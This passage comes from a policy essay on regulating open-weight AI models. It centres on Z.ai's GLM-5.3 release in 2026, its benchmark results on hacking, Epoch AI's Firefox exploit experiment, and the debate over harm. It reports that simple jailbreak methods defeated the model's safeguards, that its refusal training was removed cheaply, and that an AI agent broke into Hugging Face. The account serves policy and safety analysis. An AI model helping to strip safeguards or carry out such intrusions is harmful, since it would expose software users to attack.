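Defenders also see competition with China as a reason for urgency. Ramaswamy and Perault cite a study by their firm and OpenRouter in which Chinese open models accounted for up to 30% of all AI use in some weeks of 2025. Casado estimates that about 80% of the startups that pitch to him with an open model use a Chinese one. He and Ramaswamy fear that Chinese companies will decide when everyone else gets new models, and that their models will spread Chinese censorship, for example about Tiananmen.

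Defenders of open weights partly blame China's lead in open models on American politicians, whose threats of restrictions they say discouraged companies from publishing strong models. Casado himself gives two other causes: the runner-up in a technology often opens its products to catch up, and American companies fear copyright suits. It is hard to tell how much of China's lead would remain without the threats.

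Still, the argument suggests a reply to the objection, because restrictions can also do lasting damage. Ramaswamy compares AI to the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats, in which wide adoption mattered more than quality. A government can repeal a bad law, and he notes that Europe is already retreating from parts of its AI rules. But if programmers around the world have built on Chinese models in the meantime, repeal may not bring them back. Critics are right that a developer who waits can still publish a model later, but the market for it may have shrunk by then.

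The loss of a market is still easier to reverse than deaths in an epidemic, and China's own rise in open models shows that countries can lose such leads. An American release also gives the Chinese state the same weights as everyone else. Amodei, who shares the worry about China, thinks it doesn't matter whether Chinese models are open, because the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for the army. He would restrict chip sales.

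### Punishing misuse instead

Andreessen's essay relied on existing criminal law, and his firm has since developed this into a general principle. Perault (2025) writes in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that governments have usually regulated how people use a technology and left its development alone. No single law governs how companies build computers, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable for it.

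Ramaswamy, a former prosecutor, illustrates the principle with malware in the 2026 episode. He says that writing malware is not a crime in the United States, because security testers need the same techniques, but that sending it out to compromise other people's computers is a crime. He adds that a law about models would soon become obsolete, as every definition of AI has so far, and that nobody in 2000 could have foreseen what social media would become. He wants lawmakers to identify the gaps in existing law and deal with new risks "as they emerge".

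This is sensible advice about harms that build up slowly enough to allow a response, such as discrimination in hiring or lending, but it does not address harms that nobody can repair. If open-source developers were also free of liability for misuse, as Ramaswamy and Perault want, a company would have little legal reason to check a model before publishing it. The criminal would be liable but could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and the threat of prison will not deter someone willing to die in an attack.

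The malware comparison also helps the firm less than it seems to. If the law can punish people for distributing malware while leaving its creation alone, it could also regulate the posting of a model's weights while leaving its training alone. The parallel is imperfect, because a developer who publishes a useful model doesn't intend to harm anyone, but it shows that the law could regulate releases without restricting research.

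Andreessen's firm, a16z, does not entirely rule out stricter measures. Its plan for federal legislation lists nine aims, with punishing harmful uses first and protecting against catastrophic cyber and national security risks third. Casado concedes that people might have a different conversation about regulating development if someone showed that developers could build something they "couldn't contain". He says nobody has shown this, and that lawmakers would not know what to regulate until researchers understand the marginal risk.

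His condition is harder to meet than it sounds. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after a developer had built or released one like it. Once an open model is released, it can no longer be contained, so proof of danger can inform the decision to publish only if someone looks for it while the developer still has the only copy.

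## What happened after GLM-5.3 was released in August 2026?

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, only selected security partners would use the model in the meantime, in controlled settings. Z.ai presented the model as a benefit to defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the weights once they were public.

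*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists the universities and security companies that helped Z.ai (known as Zhipu in China) test the model, including Tsinghua University, Qi An Xin and a Tencent laboratory. All are Chinese, and together they had found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects.

DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 further, rewarding it for finding security flaws, and that the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than its designers intended. Its score rose from 24.4% to 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. This supports the critics' claim that developers cannot easily foresee what a model will be able to do. But Z.ai found out about the gain by running standard benchmarks before it published anything.

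GLM-5.3's weights went online on the evening of 28 August, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Z.ai used its own licence instead of the standard MIT licence it had chosen for GLM-5.2. Anyone may run the model, fine-tune it and sell products built on it. Only a company with annual revenue above $10 billion that wants to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service must pass a security review.

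### How capable is the model?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) based its July estimate that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months mainly on tests of GLM-5.2, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short hacking tasks, the model did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on company networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, though AISI had fewer of these tests and trusted them less. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

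AISI cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match the jump that closed models had made in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Open models had not matched it by late July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, then the best open model, could not take full control of the target on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. The leading closed models took full control on about 20.

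The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called the model "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date". Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that CAISI placed it about four months behind the best American models on a combined measure. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated a longer lag for the research organisation Epoch AI, using a different index. Both figures average over several tests, so the lag on any single skill may be shorter or longer.

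*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study Anthropic published on 29 September, reports that GLM-5.3 barely lagged behind Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld from the public, at building a complete attack without human help. This is the skill that worries people most. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 scored zero.

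| Tester | What it counted | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | ExploitBench, overall score | 54.4% | Claude Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three tries, with partial credit | 61.1% | Best US model: 100% |
| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best US model: 44.4% |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete exploits only | 50 of 410 | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |

The same benchmark yields 61% with partial credit and 12% without it. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April, whereas CAISI compared it with the best model available in September. So GLM-5.3 can be well behind the frontier and still roughly equal to a model that Anthropic had judged, less than five months earlier, too dangerous to release.

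In October the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on simulated attacks that were closer to a whole intrusion. The model completed 3 of the firm's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Such simulations are often easier than real targets. For example, the network that AISI and CAISI use has no defenders, and the attacker is not penalized for setting off an alarm.

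### What became of the safeguards

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai had added several protections during the wait: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is built into the weights that users download.

GLM-5.3's safeguards did not hold up well. Fasano and colleagues tried three simple ways around them in simulated tests, and the model complied between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the method. The same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Claude resisted them partly because it is closed, which is the critics' point. Two of the three methods need a kind of access that Anthropic does not give its customers.

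Anthropic also spent about $4,400 on computing to make a version of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed. The altered model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, compared with over 90% for the original, and did no worse on science questions. Other people had already done the same, and Vonk notes that modified copies were online within days of the release. Running one takes data-centre hardware, so an attacker has to rent machines but doesn't have to pass any vetting.

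Anthropic says Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards", while Z.ai says it spent two weeks on safeguards. As Vonk observes, both statements can be true.

### The dispute over harm

Nathan Lambert, who had argued with Xu against banning open models, said on the day of the launch that very strong hacking abilities would inevitably spread. By early October he thought the alarm had been overdone. He wrote in a post that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold set by Mythos and its weights had been public for over a month, but there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have accelerated the rise in incidents but not created a new kind of danger. In his view, people warning about open weights had in effect made "a falsifiable prediction" that current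 models would cripple digital infrastructure, and he expected it to fail. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) dates the post to 6 October and adds that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by then.

Some called the run of critical vulnerability disclosures that followed "Black October". It included flaws in GitLab and one known as PHP2Shell. The Wall Street Journal reported that emergency responders were under strain. On 29 October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published the next day, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his prediction but wrote that he was "nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a costly, forced change in how the industry maintains software, and that some people in AI safety had described the coming instability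 reasonably.

Lambert also checked what the critics had said in April. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe". Events could refute Wiblin's prediction, at least if everyone agreed on what counts as a disaster, but Anthropic's statement is too vague for a month without serious harm to count against it.

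A bigger problem with using GLM-5.3 to judge what would have happened in April is that its weights came out more than four months after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders used it to find over 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Some of these may not have been fixed, and nobody has shown how much this work helped. But if September was calm because defenders had a head start, that is evidence for holding models back. To support his claim about April, Lambert needs some reason to think the head start made little difference.

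### Epoch AI's experiment

On the day of Lambert's second post, Epoch AI published an experiment on what a criminal might do with GLM-5.3. When programmers fix a security flaw in an open-source program, the fix often appears in the public code before users receive the update. During this interval, known as the patch gap, an attacker can use the fix to find the flaw. Exploiting the flaw used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a restricted model.

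In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report giving GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each new version of the Firefox browser, using only information that was public when that version came out. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 in computing per version. An attacker could have stolen files and saved passwords from someone who merely opened the attacker's web page.

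The $1,000 covers only the attack itself, once everything is set up. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including a realistic offline test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second flaw that was not yet public. Epoch reported it and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed it on 27 October, so future attacks of this kind should be harder. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome cost about $100,000 and all failed.

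Still, this is better evidence of danger than a benchmark score, because the targets were browsers in use at the time. Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3, so Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to ship them faster. The researchers do not say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall. In this case their research helped defenders, because Mozilla learned of a flaw it had not known about.

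### How much can a few months show?

The October disclosures do not refute Lambert. A disclosure means that someone found a flaw and reported it, which is usually what a defender does. Many disclosures could mean that software is becoming safer, although attackers can also use each one to find weaknesses in machines that nobody has updated. The disclosures are also limited evidence about open models in particular, because closed models find flaws too, and Anthropic's partners had been using them to do so since April. Lambert discounts the Binance theft because criminals were robbing cryptocurrency firms long before AI could help.

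The lack of attributed attacks does little to confirm his view either. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI was able to identify its own models as responsible. A criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on rented machines leaves no record with Z.ai, and the malicious code may not show which model wrote it. Attacks with open models are therefore less likely to be traced than attacks with closed ones, so a count of known cases will make open models look safer than they are.

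The known cases are also ambiguous. In the week GLM-5.3 launched, before its weights were public, Axios reported that researchers at the firm Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is the software that lets a model take actions, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model, so the description "open-source AI agents" does not establish that the attackers used open weights.

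Lambert's evidence also covers a short period, since he published his first post only 39 days after the release. Suppose that serious attacks with the model happen at random and that investigators trace every one. If attacks happened once a week on average, the chance of seeing none in 39 days would be under 1%, so a quiet period would be good evidence against a danger of that size. The chance would be about 28% if they happened once a month and about 90% if they happened once a year, so a quiet period would be almost no evidence against yearly attacks. Lambert's evidence is therefore good against the idea, which some people did believe, that open release would bring immediate chaos, but the critics are mainly concerned with rare and very large harms, and it is poor evidence against the idea that open release raises the chance of a disaster in any given year.

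### What did the two-week wait achieve?

In the invented example earlier, waiting was valuable because the developer would publish the model only if it proved safe. Z.ai set its publication date before the evaluation began and kept to it. It might have postponed if a partner had found something alarming, but the wait seems to have been more for preparation than for deciding whether to publish.

Security partners got the model only two weeks before everyone else, while Anthropic's partners had months with Mythos Preview. People removed the refusal training from published copies within days. Ament and colleagues met no refusals from any hosting provider, including Z.ai, after describing their attacks as a security exercise. The licence does little against misuse because it requires a security review only for very large companies.

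The wait also did not apply to every GLM-5.3 model. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported that by 27 August Z.ai had already published a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. Anthropic later used Flash to turn a known Chrome flaw into a working attack, which took 20 minutes of human attention and about $20 of computing at Z.ai's prices.

Outside findings could not affect the decision during the two weeks, because CAISI's assessment came 20 days after the weights were public and Anthropic's came 32 days after. If Z.ai had given such testers access on 14 August and waited five or six weeks, it would probably have had their results while it could still act on them.
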